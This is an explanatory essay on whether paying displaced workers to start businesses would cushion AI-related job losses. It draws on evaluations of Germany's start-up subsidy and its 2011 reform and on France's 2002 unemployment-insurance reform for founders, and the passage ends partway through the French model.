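# Would Paying Displaced Workers to Start Firms Cushion AI-Driven Job Loss?

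## What start-up subsidies pay for and how their effects are counted

A start-up subsidy gives an unemployed person public money, or insurance, while they start a business, usually for six to fifteen months. It is part of active labour market policy, the welfare spending that tries to move jobless people back into work, which also includes training and wage subsidies. Some European schemes date from the 1970s, and fifteen European Union member states run one, according to the OECD's *Designing effective welfare bridges to support business creation by the unemployed* (2023). Most schemes are small, and the great majority of countries the OECD compared spend less than 1% of their active labour market budget on start-up support. Germany is the large exception, with up to 250,000 recipients a year in the 2000s, according to Marco Caliendo's *Start-up subsidies for the unemployed* (2016), a review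 of the evidence from industrialised countries.

In 2026 AI companies and commentators proposed similar support for displaced workers, meaning people who lost a job because the work itself disappeared. The older schemes are the best available evidence on whether this would help, but their results need careful interpretation because the number of firms a programme pays for can differ greatly from the number of jobs it adds.

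### Layoffs attributed to AI in late 2026

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies the job cuts employers announce, has counted 214,218 AI-related cuts since 2023. Employers announced 142,393 of these in the first eleven months of 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, including 20,992 in November (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Over the same eleven months, they announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons, 41% below the 2025 figure (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of announced cuts, a larger share than in 2025.

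The number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI varied widely by month, with 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October, before a rebound in November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI, as technology companies do.

Both counts cover only announced cuts for which the employer named AI. They miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. They may also include cuts a company would have made anyway, since nobody checks the stated reason. Announcements can also come years before the cuts. Procter & Gamble's plan, made public in November, is to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, roughly twice the average of its layoff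 count.

Neither figure is large beside the American labour market. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% and 7.8 million a year earlier. The rate makes the labour market look slightly better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes that month's dip to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000, while payrolls fell by 6,000. AI layoffs can still do considerable harm to the people they reach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, with job searches about five weeks longer.

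### What an unemployed founder lacks

Someone who leaves a job to start a firm usually has savings, a recent salary to show a bank and colleagues who may become customers. Caliendo describes the disadvantages of founders who start out unemployed. Banks almost never lend to people without a wage, because they expect defaults, and these founders have less personal and family money to draw on. They lose contacts and practical knowledge during months out of work, and some lenders and customers treat unemployment itself as a bad sign. Many also start in a hurry because no employer has made them an offer, which researchers call a necessity start-up. They spend little time on a business plan and tend to have weaker ideas.

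A founder who gives up unemployment benefit to open a business may have neither a year later. The European Commission's *Activating jobseekers through entrepreneurship* (2014), a review of schemes in 29 countries, concluded that income security in the first months matters more to unemployed founders than block loans or investment subsidies. This fits the workers now losing jobs to AI fairly well. Goldman's economists see AI's drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A designer who sets up alone needs little equipment but has to pay the rent while looking for clients.

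### Forms of support

The most common subsidy is a monthly payment in place of unemployment benefit. In Germany, founders receive their usual benefit amount for six months, plus €300 a month towards social security contributions. They can receive the €300 for another nine months if the business is active. Finland has paid a flat sum, on average about €590 a month, for up to three six-month periods. Payments based on past earnings appeal to people who had good salaries, whereas the OECD suggests that fixed or longer-lasting payments do more to attract women and people with little schooling.

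Other schemes work as insurance. Founders keep their claim to unemployment benefits and draw on it while the business earns too little to live on, for up to fifteen months in the French version. This costs little when a business does well from the start. But founders may receive less as they earn more, which weakens their incentive to find more customers.

A third possibility is for the state to pay some or all of the person's remaining unemployment benefit as a lump sum. This provides capital for a van or a lease but leaves little or no benefit to claim if the firm fails. Other schemes cost less. Some keep paying unemployment benefit but waive the usual duty to look for a job, which a person setting up a firm can hardly meet. American self-employment assistance does this for up to six months. Other programmes offer training or advice, followed by a small grant.

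Most of these schemes draw on the founder's existing unemployment benefit, and six months of subsidy typically uses up six months of benefit. According to the OECD, people who know this rule and had planned to start a firm when their benefit ran out have to start sooner to get the subsidy, which saves public money. The OECD also notes that people who learn of the rule too late have no benefit left to convert. In the United States, 1.9 million people had been jobless for 27 weeks or more in November 2026, already longer than self-employment assistance pays.

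The exchange also affects the subsidy's net cost. If the founder would otherwise have spent six months on benefit, the only extra cost to the state is the top-up. If the founder would have found a job after two months, the state also pays four months of benefit that it would have saved. Germany has tried several ways of covering founders afterwards, including voluntary insurance, under which twelve monthly contributions buy six months of benefit if the firm closes.

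### Survival and deadweight

The survival rate, the share of new firms still run by their founder after a stated time, is the figure ministries quote most. It tends to look good, with 70% to 90% of subsidised firms still operating one to two years after founding in most countries that Caliendo reviews. But the rates are measured at different times. The review gives 40% for Denmark a year after the subsidy ended, 93% for Spain two years after founding, and 36% for Finland after eight years. A founder who is living on the subsidy has little reason to close, so an early survival rate partly reflects the payment itself.

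Survival rates also do not show what owners earn. Some founders work long hours for less than the minimum wage, with less social protection than employees have. The European Commission points to bogus self-employment, in which an employer lets a worker go and buys the same work from them as a contractor. Such a firm can survive for years without adding any work to the economy. Survival rates can also understate the benefits of subsidies, because founders sometimes close firms for good reasons. In Australia, 56% of subsidised firms were still operating two years after support ended, but 84% of founders were in work, because many of those whose firms had closed had found paid jobs.

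Deadweight is subsidy paid to people who would have started the same firm, with the same success, without it. Evaluators usually survey founders only about whether they would have started anyway, which overstates deadweight because the subsidy may still have improved the firm's chances. In one study in Caliendo's review, 49% of subsidised firms counted as possible deadweight based on the founder's intention alone. The share fell to 21% once the researchers also considered whether the subsidy had helped the firm survive its first six months. With a narrower test, which counted only people who had registered as unemployed to get the subsidy, the same adjustment reduced the share from 23% to 9%.

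The lower figures also call for some caution. The subsidy pays the founder's living costs for the first six months, so a firm it keeps open in month five may still close in month eight. Founders can only guess what they would have done without the subsidy, and people who have just received public money have a motive to call it decisive. According to the European Commission's reading of the national evidence, deadweight also tends to be higher among the better educated. If AI mainly displaces well-qualified office workers, a scheme for them would probably waste more money in this way than one for low-skilled workers.

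### Selection, matching and randomised trials

A selection effect is a difference in results caused by who enters a programme rather than by what the programme does. It can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Germany's subsidised founders are more often highly educated, middle-aged and male than other unemployed people, and look more like ordinary founders. Many would have done well without the subsidy. American states have instead used statistical profiling to pick participants who are unlikely to find a job soon, so a plain comparison would make that programme look worse than it is.

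Evaluators need a comparison group to estimate what participants would have done without the programme. One way to build one is matching. Researchers pair each subsidised founder with an unemployed person who did not enter the scheme but is the same age, with the same schooling and similar past wages and time out of work, then compare how the two fare over the following years. Matching can't account for differences missing from the records. If two accountants look identical on paper but one has a former client who has promised work, that accountant is more likely both to apply for the subsidy and to succeed, so comparing the two would overstate the subsidy's effect.

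A randomised trial avoids the problem by letting chance decide who gets the offer. With enough people, both groups will contain about the same number of accountants with a client waiting. The researcher must then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, including those who took the offer and never opened a business, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection. If only a third of the people offered help use it, the average effect also includes the other two-thirds, which dilutes the result. A trial also tests only one programme, on the people who volunteered for it, in the economy of that year. There are few trials in this field, and most studies in Caliendo's review only describe what happened to participants.

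The choice of comparison group also determines which question a study answers. If the aim is to get people back into work, subsidised founders should be compared with unemployed people who did not start a firm, and they usually do much better. If the aim is to create strong businesses, the comparison should be with founders who had no support. Here the evidence on survival is mixed, and subsidised firms tend to grow more slowly and innovate less. The long disagreement over these subsidies is therefore partly about their purpose. The OECD notes that the entrepreneurship scholar Scott Shane has called targeting subsidies at unemployed people "bad public policy", arguing that the same tax money would do more for more productive founders. Labour economists mostly reply that the money has served its purpose if a modest firm keeps its owner off benefits. A government that promotes a scheme as both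 job insurance and industrial policy will find evidence of both success and failure in the same data.

### Displacement

Displacement is the jobs or sales that existing firms lose because subsidised firms take their customers or workers. This is separate from the earlier job loss that makes someone a "displaced worker". For example, a bookkeeper whose rent the state pays can charge less than existing firms, and may win ten clients without increasing the amount of bookkeeping done in the town.

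Matching studies and randomised trials both miss the business that a subsidised firm takes from an incumbent, because they follow participants and the incumbent usually isn't one. A trial can even count this business twice. If a subsidised bookkeeper takes clients from one in the comparison group, the researcher records a gain for the first and a loss for the second, which makes the programme look more effective than it is.

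Caliendo concedes that hard evidence on displacement is lacking, but expects the damage to be manageable because most schemes pay small sums for a short time. That is a reasonable guess for small schemes, but much less reassuring for one that sends large numbers of people from the same few occupations into the same local markets at once. Some governments try to prevent displacement through their rules. Sweden, for example, excludes firms that would distort competition, and all of agriculture and transport. Displacement may have some benefits, since customers may get a better or cheaper service and existing firms may improve under pressure, but the jobs lost still have to be subtracted from any count of new jobs.

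### One hundred founders

In an invented example, a ministry subsidises 100 unemployed people who start firms. A few years later, 70 of the firms are still open, and each provides a job for its founder and, on average, half a job for someone else. Without these corrections, the ministry could announce 105 jobs.

If 40 of the 100 founders would have started firms anyway and done just as well, their 28 surviving firms can't be credited to the subsidy. The other 60 founders have 42 surviving firms, which provide 63 jobs. If half of those jobs displace existing ones, the net gain is about 31 jobs. At €10,000 per founder, close to what the average German recipient receives with the full extension, the cost per job rises from about €9,500 before these adjustments to about €32,000. However, a good part of that money would have been paid as unemployment benefit anyway.

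| Step | Jobs left |
|---|---|
| 70 surviving firms, 1.5 jobs each | 105 |
| Remove the 40 founders who would have started anyway | 63 |
| Remove the half that displace existing jobs | about 31 |
| Remove 20 founders who would have found paid work | about 11 |

Each step rests on a disputable assumption. If the subsidy did help the 40 and kept open four firms that would otherwise have closed, the estimate rises by six jobs before displacement, or three after it. The displacement share is the least certain number, and each ten percentage points added to it lowers the estimate by about six jobs.

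The last row of the table subtracts founders who would by now have had a paid job without the subsidy. Suppose that is true of 20 of the 42 surviving founders. Subtracting them is right if the jobs they passed up stay empty. But if other unemployed people take those jobs, there is nothing to subtract, because the founders have made room for them. With unemployment at 4.0%, some of those vacancies would probably go unfilled. In a deep slump, or after a wave of AI layoffs in which dozens of people compete for each opening, almost all would be filled, and the subsidy would look better on this row. It might look worse on the row above, because customers would be short of money too.

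## Germany: the largest programme and its 2011 cutback

Germany has paid unemployed people to start firms since 1986, and did so on a very large scale from 2002 to 2011, so its results are the most useful for thinking about mass job loss. The records are also unusually good. The Hartz reforms, a package of labour-market laws from the early 2000s, required evaluations of such programmes, and economists have since followed several groups of founders through official employment records and telephone interviews. The government cut the programme back sharply at the end of 2011, so researchers can compare a large, open scheme with a small, selective one.

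### From the bridging allowance to the Gründungszuschuss

By the early 2000s the original scheme, the bridging allowance, paid founders their usual unemployment benefit for six months, plus an amount for social security. In 2003 the Hartz reforms added a second subsidy, nicknamed the "Ich-AG", or "Me, Inc." It paid a fixed €600 a month in the first year, €360 in the second and €240 in the third, as long as the founder earned no more than €25,000 a year. Because the bridging allowance depended on past wages, it suited people who had earned well, while the Ich-AG suited those who had earned little.

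As many as 350,000 people entered the two schemes in 2004. In the other years from 2002 to 2011, between 120,000 and 250,000 entered each year, according to Bellmann, Caliendo and Tübbicke (2017) in *The Post-Reform Effectiveness of the New German Start-Up Subsidy for the Unemployed*. Germany had three to five million registered unemployed at the time, so between 3% and almost 10% of them took a start-up subsidy each year. The yearly budget reached €3.5 billion. Start-up subsidies made up nearly 17% of Germany's spending on active labour market policy in 2004, according to Caliendo and Künn (2011) in *Start-up Subsidies for the Unemployed: Long-Term Evidence and Effect Heterogeneity*.

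In August 2006 the government replaced both schemes with a single one, the Gründungszuschuss, or start-up grant. Applicants needed at least 90 days of unemployment benefit left and a business plan approved by an outside body, such as a chamber of commerce. Anyone who met these conditions had a legal right to the money. For nine months founders received an amount equal to their unemployment benefit, plus €300 for social security. They could receive the €300 alone for another six months if they showed that the business was active and still needed help. Founders received an average of about €13,100 in total.

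About 62% of founders got the extra six months, according to *Catching up or Lagging Behind?* (Caliendo, Künn and Weißenberger, 2019). Most of the others never applied. Of those without the extension, a third thought €300 a month was not worth the paperwork, 18% didn't know the extension existed, and 9% applied but were turned down.

Between 119,000 and 147,000 people entered the Gründungszuschuss each year from 2007 to 2011. Subsidised founders accounted for 40% to 60% of full-time business start-ups in Germany between 2006 and 2011, depending on the data source. The scheme covered only people with unemployment insurance. Those on tax-funded welfare, who made up roughly 70% of the unemployed by 2012, had to apply for a separate subsidy called Einstiegsgeld. Take-up among the insured was therefore well above the percentages for all unemployed people.

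### Founders compared with other unemployed people

Caliendo and Künn studied whether the bridging allowance and the Ich-AG made participants better off. They combined official records with surveys of participants and of unemployed people who had joined neither scheme. Five years after starting, over 80% of participants were in work, either in their own firm or for an employer. *Start-up subsidies for the unemployed*, Caliendo's later review, reports an employment gain of 14.5 to 22 percentage points after about four and a half years. By then, 60% to 70% of the founders, depending on the group, were still running their firms.

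The employment gain is much smaller than the survival rate. If a little over 80% of participants were in work and the subsidy accounts for 14.5 to 22 points of that, around 60% to 65% would have been in work without it. The gain is still large for a labour-market programme, and it lasted for years after the payments stopped.

The estimate depends on the comparison group, which Caliendo and Künn built by propensity score matching. This method compares people whose records suggest they were about equally likely to take the subsidy. Bellmann and colleagues used it for people who started firms in early 2012, and their study illustrates how much adjustment it can take. For each participant, they drew 20 unemployed people who had not applied, gave each an invented start month, and picked the most similar to interview. Even so, male participants differed significantly from the comparison men on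 48 of 75 characteristics. After the researchers weighted the comparison group, only two of these differences remained.

The weights cannot adjust for unrecorded differences between the two groups. People in the comparison group had, by definition, not applied for a start-up subsidy, and many of them probably had no business idea.

Researchers have tested how serious this is. An earlier study by Caliendo, Künn and Weißenberger, described by Bellmann and colleagues, added measures of personality, including willingness to take risks and the belief that one controls one's own life. These traits helped predict who took the subsidy, but leaving them out made no significant difference to the estimated effects. *New evidence on long-term effects of start-up subsidies* (Caliendo and Tübbicke, 2020) instead used regional differences in approval. After 2011 some local employment offices approved applications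 much more readily than others, so similar people could have different chances of a subsidy depending on where they lived. Estimates based on these differences were close to those from matching. This method works only if unemployed people in areas with generous offices did not fare differently for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for regional conditions, but no adjustment can rule this out completely.

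I would expect some upward bias to remain, though probably not enough to explain effects of this size.

The gains were largest for people who have trouble finding a job, such as low-skilled and migrant workers, because many of them stay out of work without the subsidy. By the same logic, a scheme for well-qualified office workers would produce smaller gains for as long as those workers can find other jobs.

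### How many would have started anyway

The deadweight estimates in Caliendo's review fall from 49% to 21%, or from 23% to 9% on the narrower definition, once researchers count the subsidy's help in the first six months. That correction matters only if the firms outlived the payments, and most did. Among men who started in early 2009, 79.7% were still running the same business as their main activity after 19 months, when all payments had ended. Bellmann and colleagues found a jump in closures in the tenth month, just after the nine months of full benefit ran out, but few founders quit in any one month. However, these averages cover all founders, and those who needed the subsidy to survive the first six months were probably more likely to close later, so the true share of deadweight may be somewhat above 21%.

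Caliendo and colleagues also put the subsidy's net cost at about €4,900 per founder. The average payment was €13,650, close to the €13,100 in other German work, but founders gave up their remaining benefit entitlement, on average eight months at €1,093 a month. In 2009 a wage subsidy cost about €4,150 per participant and a public employment scheme €8,200.

The €4,900 figure assumes that founders would otherwise have drawn all eight months of benefit. If they had found jobs after four months on average, the figure would be about €9,300.

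### Subsidised and ordinary founders

Caliendo and colleagues compared two groups of men who started full-time businesses in the first quarter of 2009, during a deep recession. One group had received the Gründungszuschuss. The other group, the ordinary founders, got no subsidy and had been in a job, at university or otherwise not unemployed just before starting. The researchers interviewed 1,478 subsidised and 930 ordinary founders after about 19 months, then reached 827 and 453 of them again after 40 months. They weighted the answers to correct for people who dropped out.

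| | Subsidised, 19 months | Ordinary, 19 months | Subsidised, 40 months | Ordinary, 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still running the same business as main activity | 79.7% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 77.9% |
| Extra jobs per surviving firm | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Extra jobs per firm founded | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Had received a loan | 21% | 36% | 29% | 44% |

Subsidised founders had a higher survival rate than ordinary founders at 19 months but a lower one at 40. The subsidy probably contributed to their early lead, since it had ended only a few months before the first interview. The survival rate of ordinary founders then rose, which was possible because the researchers counted only people whose business was their main activity. Some 11% of ordinary founders were running their businesses part-time at the first interview, mostly while studying, and later returned to them full-time. Another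 5% gave up their businesses as their main activity over the same period.

Most founders who had given up their businesses were not back on benefits. After 40 months, close to 20% of the subsidised men had moved into paid jobs and 3.3% were unemployed. Among the ordinary founders, 13.2% had moved into paid jobs and 1.2% were unemployed. More than nine in ten men in each group were working, either in their own firm or in a paid job.

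The extra jobs in the table do not include the founder's own, and part-time workers count as half. Among subsidised firms still open at 40 months, 45% had at least one employee, and those firms averaged 3.3 full-time equivalents. Two-thirds of the ordinary firms had employees, with an average of 7.2. Once closures are counted, only about a third of the subsidised men who started a firm in 2009 employed anyone three years later, and the average of one extra job per founder comes from this minority.

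The subsidised firms were also less inventive. By 40 months, 2.2% of them had applied for a patent, compared with 5.9% of ordinary firms, and 9.1% had applied to protect a brand or company identity, compared with 15.5%. Patents are a poor measure of inventiveness for hairdressers and consultants, but subsidised owners were also less likely to report developing new ideas (37.6% against 44.3%).

Subsidised founders made a reasonable living. Their net income rose from about €2,400 to €2,800 a month, compared with around €2,000 for a typical male employee, and their monthly gap with ordinary founders shrank from €700 to about €230. But the hourly gap widened from €4.10 at the first interview to €6.60 at the second, so longer hours probably account for part of the monthly catch-up.

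Caliendo and colleagues then tried to explain the gaps between subsidised and ordinary founders with 70 characteristics recorded at the start, such as schooling, work history, parents' occupations, industry and starting capital. These explained the whole difference in survival. Past employment alone explained all of it, and having self-employed parents or taking over a family firm accounted for about half.

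The same list explained only 15% of the difference in whether a firm had any employees at 40 months. Adding two measures of access to credit raised this to 28%. Subsidised founders were more likely to have wanted a loan and not got one (16% against 11%), but less likely to want one at all. Adding whether the firm already had an employee at 19 months raised the share explained to over 60%. This is weak evidence about causes, because a firm that hires early has already shown that it means to grow. Many subsidised founders probably wanted a job for themselves and planned a business of that size. A monthly living allowance would not change those plans or pay for machinery.

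These figures don't measure the subsidy's effect, because the two groups differed before any payments began, but they do set a limit on what to expect. Caliendo and colleagues consider the one extra job per founder a substantial addition to the founder's own job. They also say they cannot account for displacement, which economists have tried to measure with industry data in France.

### The 2011 reform

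The government wanted to save money and stop paying people who did not need help. The new rules took effect on 28 December 2011.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit left when applying | at least 90 days | at least 150 days |
| Right to the subsidy | yes, if conditions met | no, the caseworker decides |
| Benefit plus €300 a month | 9 months | 6 months |
| €300 a month alone, on application | 6 months | 9 months |
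| Average total payment | about €13,100 | about €10,350 |
| New entrants | 134,000 (2011) | 20,000 (2012) |

The rule on remaining benefit excluded people who had been unemployed for a while or had worked too little to build up a long claim. It also made entrants give up more benefit. Someone who gives up five months has less to fall back on than someone who gives up three, and so has more reason to keep the firm going.

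Once applicants lost their legal right to the subsidy, caseworkers decided who received it. German law requires caseworkers to put placement in ordinary jobs first. In a 2015 study based on interviews with staff and applicants, summarised by Bellmann and colleagues, Bernhard and Grüttner found that caseworkers most often refused people when they saw enough vacancies in the applicant's line of work. Caseworkers also refused some people because their business idea looked hopeless, and others because it looked so good that they seemed not to need the subsidy.

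The cut in payments was milder. Founders lost three months of benefit but gained three months of the €300, and the share who received the longer, smaller payment fell from 62% to 57%. Together these changes reduced the average total payment by about a fifth.

Entries fell by 85% in a year and had recovered only to about 30,000 by 2015. Spending fell from €1.68 billion in 2011 to €0.23 billion in 2013. Refusals explain little of the decline. *Do Start-Up Subsidies for the Unemployed Affect Participants' Well-Being?* (Caliendo and Tübbicke, 2019) reports that caseworkers rejected about 30% of applications in 2012, which implies fewer than 30,000 applications that year. Most of the missing founders either no longer qualified or never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal or thought the smaller sum was not worth the trouble.

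People who entered the programme after the cutback differed from earlier entrants. The share of women rose from 34.5% to 43.5%. Among men, the share with a university degree rose from 24% to 34%, and the share living in eastern Germany, where jobs were scarcer, rose from 22% to 34%. Manufacturing fell from 15% of men's firms to under 4%, while services grew from 36% to 51%. More founders had no experience in their industry, including a fifth of the women.

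### Better design or better selection

In the first results after the reform, Bellmann and colleagues estimated that the new version raised the share of men in work after 18 months by 25.8 percentage points and the share of women by 30.4 points. Estimates for the old version after 21 months were around 14 points for men and 19 for women. Men who took the new subsidy earned about €950 a month more than their comparison group, and women about €530 more.

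Caliendo and Tübbicke (2021), in *Design and Effectiveness of Start-up Subsidies*, tested whether the reform had caused the improvement by tracking a total of 5,039 founders and non-founders from 2009 and 2012 for 40 months. They weighted the 2009 founders to resemble those of 2012 in schooling, past earnings and other recorded characteristics, then measured how much the gap between founders and non-founders had widened between the two years. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any hidden advantage that founders have, provided the advantage was equally large in both years.

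On this measure, the reform added 3.4 months of work over the 40 months and raised the share in work at the end by 7 percentage points. The effect on earnings did not change significantly. The researchers describe the improvement as 7% to 10%, relative to how much participants worked on average. The extra 3.4 months is closer to 40% of the old programme's effect, which was about nine months of extra work.

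Founders' employment hardly changed. The 2009 founders spent 38.3 of the 40 months in work, and the 2012 founders spent 38.5. Neither group could have done much better, since the measure counts a founder as employed from the first month, however little the firm earns. The estimated effect grew because the average for the comparison group, similar people without the subsidy, fell from 27.3 months to 23.2.

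Better selection could explain this. If caseworkers stopped subsidising people who would soon have found a job, the subsidy would make more difference to the remaining participants, who would have poor prospects without it. The interviews with caseworkers and the shift towards eastern Germany both fit this. But the comparison group might also have done worse for reasons unrelated to the reform. German growth was slow in 2012 and 2013 after a strong rebound from the recession, so fewer jobs may have been available. Caliendo and Tübbicke adjusted for local unemployment, vacancies and output, and their estimates barely changed.

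The comparison group also matched the founders less closely in 2012 than in 2009. In 2009, 58% of the comparison group and 53% of the founders had an upper secondary school certificate; in 2012, the figures were 41% and 61%. The weighting removed these differences, but there were more of them in 2012, so there may also have been more hidden ones. Caliendo and Tübbicke checked this by simulating an unrecorded trait that was as closely tied to schooling, earnings or earlier self-employment as real traits are. The estimated gain in the months after the subsidy ended stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 in every version. They acknowledge that a trait distributed in some other way could still undermine the result.

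The researchers cannot separate the effects of stricter entry from those of lower payments. I think better selection more likely explains most of the improvement, since founders did no better than before. Cutting the full benefit by three months did no visible harm to the people who were admitted. Among men, 93.7% were self-employed after 18 months, up from 86.7% before the reform, and closures no longer jumped when the full payment ended. A government could probably pay for six months instead of nine and lose little.

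The smaller programme also produced far less extra work in total. If the 2009 effect held for the 134,000 people who entered in 2011, the subsidy gave them about 1.2 million extra months of work over the following 40 months. The 20,000 who entered in 2012 gained about 250,000. Each extra month cost about €1,500 in payments under the old rules and €840 under the new ones, before subtracting any savings on benefits. The reform made each extra month much cheaper, but the total gain fell by roughly four-fifths. Bellmann and colleagues point out that some of the firms people never started might have succeeded, so the country as a whole could have lost from the change.

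### Founders' satisfaction and insurance

Employment and income figures don't capture the risks that founders take on. In their 2019 study, Caliendo and Tübbicke asked 1,248 people who had entered the programme in early 2012, and 1,204 similar people who had not, to rate their satisfaction with several parts of their lives from one to seven. After 40 months, the founders were about 0.3 points more satisfied with their work than the non-participants, but nearly 0.6 points less satisfied with their social security. Their satisfaction with life in general was higher at 20 months but no different at 40. They were not significantly more satisfied with their income, although the programme had raised their earnings by about €910 a month.

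The worry about social security has a basis in fact. Employees in Germany pay into unemployment and pension insurance automatically, while most self-employed people have to arrange their own. The subsidy reduced the share paying into unemployment insurance by over 20 percentage points and the share saving for retirement by about 5 percentage points. Founders can join the voluntary unemployment insurance only within three months of starting, and they must have worked as employees for at least 12 of the previous 24 months. Some may have missed the deadline because they did not know about it, and others may have preferred to put the money into the business.

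A founder who had already lost one job because demand for their work changed could therefore lose the next one with no insurance. Caliendo and Tübbicke suggest telling founders about the deadline and tying some of the later support to insurance and pension contributions. This would be cheap and seems sensible for any scheme aimed at people in shrinking occupations.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

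The payments are the same today as after the 2011 reform, according to beta Institut (2026), a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on social law. Applicants start with an appointment at the employment agency. According to FIM-Portal, an official catalogue of public services, they must be below the standard retirement age and have a certificate from a chamber, a bank or another expert body that the business is viable. They may have to pay for the certificate.

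Until the end of 2022, caseworkers had to try to place people in ordinary jobs before they considered the subsidy. Since the start of 2023, self-employment has ranked equally with a job, according to DIHK (2026), the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of industry and commerce. The chambers' opinions on business plans for subsidy applications have more than doubled in number since 2023 and now make up 78% of all the opinions they write for founders seeking public support.

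The total number of recipients is harder to establish, because the chambers count applications and other bodies can also certify plans. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, had an average of 429,000 people on its insurance-funded programmes in 2025, when 2.95 million people were unemployed. Of these participants, 155,000 were in training and 94,000 were receiving career guidance or apprenticeship support. The remaining 180,000 were spread across the start-up subsidy and all other measures, so the subsidy must be far smaller than it was in the 2000s.

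The subsidy also supports a smaller share of German founders than it once did. About 690,000 people started a business in 2025, up from 585,000 the year before, according to the state development bank's *Germany is seeing a sharp rise in entrepreneurial activity* (KfW Research, 2026). But 483,000 of them did so part-time, which does not qualify for the subsidy, leaving about 207,000 full-time founders, hardly more than in 2024. If 30,000 of these had the subsidy, the number who received it in 2015, that would be about 15%, compared with at least 40% before the reform.

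People now seeking start-up advice in Germany resemble the displaced workers the 2026 proposals are meant to help. DIHK reports that job cuts, insolvencies and technological change in German industry are pushing well-qualified employees to consider self-employment, usually in small service businesses that are easy to enter. About 36% of people who seek start-up advice from the chambers do so mainly because they lack other work, the highest share in eleven years.

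Founders' plans have become weaker. Advisers found gaps in basic business skills in 49% of the plans they saw and poor thinking about finance in 44%. More applicants also bring plans written with AI, including plans for the subsidy. That may help people who have a good idea but write badly. It also makes a well-written plan weaker evidence that the founder has thought the business through, and the German system relies on the plan to screen applicants.

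The evaluations all predate the 2023 change, and there is reason to expect weaker results now. Caseworkers used to refuse most people who could find a job, and this is probably why the programme's effect rose after 2011. With looser screening, more of the money will go to people who would have found work anyway, unless German employers are hiring so little that few of them could. Germany had 467 unemployed people for every 100 registered vacancies in 2025, up from 402 in 2024.

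## France's 2002 reform: insuring unemployed founders

A German founder receives the subsidy whether the new business does well or badly. Since 2002 France has relied more on insurance, which pays out only when the business does badly. In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of introducing this insurance. Their data covered firms across the whole French economy, so they could also follow the existing firms that the newcomers competed with, which the German studies could not do.

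### What the reform guaranteed

French unions and employers run unemployment insurance jointly. In January 2001 they signed an agreement, known as PARE, which took effect that July. Nobody advertised its provisions for founders until 2002, and the main publicity campaign began that September.

Before the reform, unemployed people who opened a business lost their remaining benefit, even if the business failed soon after. Under the new rules, founders whose business brought in less than their benefit could draw the difference. They also had up to three years to reclaim any unused benefit if the firm failed.

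This kind of insurance helps only people who are unsure how their business will do. Suppose a founder is entitled to a benefit of €1,200 a month. If the business is certain to earn €2,000, the founder never needs the top-up, so the reform changes nothing. If it is certain to earn €800, the top-up brings the total to €1,200, which the founder could have had without opening a business. But if the business is equally likely to earn €2,400 or nothing, the old rules gave the founder an average of €1,200, the same as the benefit, with an even chance of no income at all. Most cautious people would turn that down. Under the new rules, the founder gets either €2,400 or €1,200, and so never does worse than by staying unemployed.

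Hombert and colleagues describe the top-up as falling by one euro for every euro earned, but under the formula in their footnote it fell by less. The agency divided a founder's monthly income by their old daily wage and withheld that many days of benefit. Someone who used to earn €70 a day and received €42 a day in benefit would lose ten days, or €420, after earning €700 in a month. The founder could also use the withheld days later. Even a person certain of a low income from the firm therefore gained a little by starting it.

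Other founders got less than the rules provided for. When the agency did not know what a business earned, it assumed an income of €512.83 a month in the first calendar year and €769.17 in the second, and cut the benefit accordingly. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government conceded that this could be an obstacle for some founders.

Some unemployed founders already had protection before the 2002 reform, through a scheme called ACCRE that exempted them from social security contributions for a year. According to Redor (2017), in *Do public subsidies have an impact on start-ups survival rates?*, from 1998 recipients also kept their unemployment benefit for 12 to 15 months if the firm paid them nothing, and recovered their entitlement if it failed in that time. About 40% of founders who had been unemployed for less than a year received ACCRE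 in 1998. For founders like these, the reform lengthened an existing guarantee and extended it to those who drew some income from the firm.

### Why the spread of talent matters

Insurance could attract people who had not started firms because they were cautious, or because they were not very good at business. Hombert and colleagues distinguish the two groups using a model in which everyone chooses between starting a firm and taking a job that pays a wage of 1.

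A founder first discovers whether the idea has a market. With probability 1 − *q* it has none, and the founder receives the insurance payment *b*. With probability *q* the firm survives and earns a profit π, which rises with the founder's ability θ. People dislike risk, which the model captures by valuing income at its logarithm. Starting a firm is therefore worthwhile only if

*q* log π(θ) + (1 − *q*) log *b* > log 1 = 0

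If half of all ideas have a market, the profit must exceed 1/*b*. When failure pays a quarter of the wage, a successful firm has to earn four times the wage to make the risk worth taking, and when failure pays half the wage, twice the wage is enough. More generous insurance lowers the ability threshold for starting a firm, so people just below the old threshold now start one. The model assumes that they could not have bought the same protection from a bank or an investor.

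The effect on the number and quality of firms depends on how widely ability varies. The model uses a Pareto distribution, in which many people are near the minimum ability and a few are far above it. The share of people who start firms is (θ₀/θ*)^φ, where θ₀ is the lowest ability, θ* is the ability threshold for starting a firm, and φ is higher when people's abilities are more similar. For 14% more firms to open, the threshold has to fall by about 8% if φ is 1.5, but by only 1.3% if φ is 10. Founders' average ability falls by the same percentage as the threshold.

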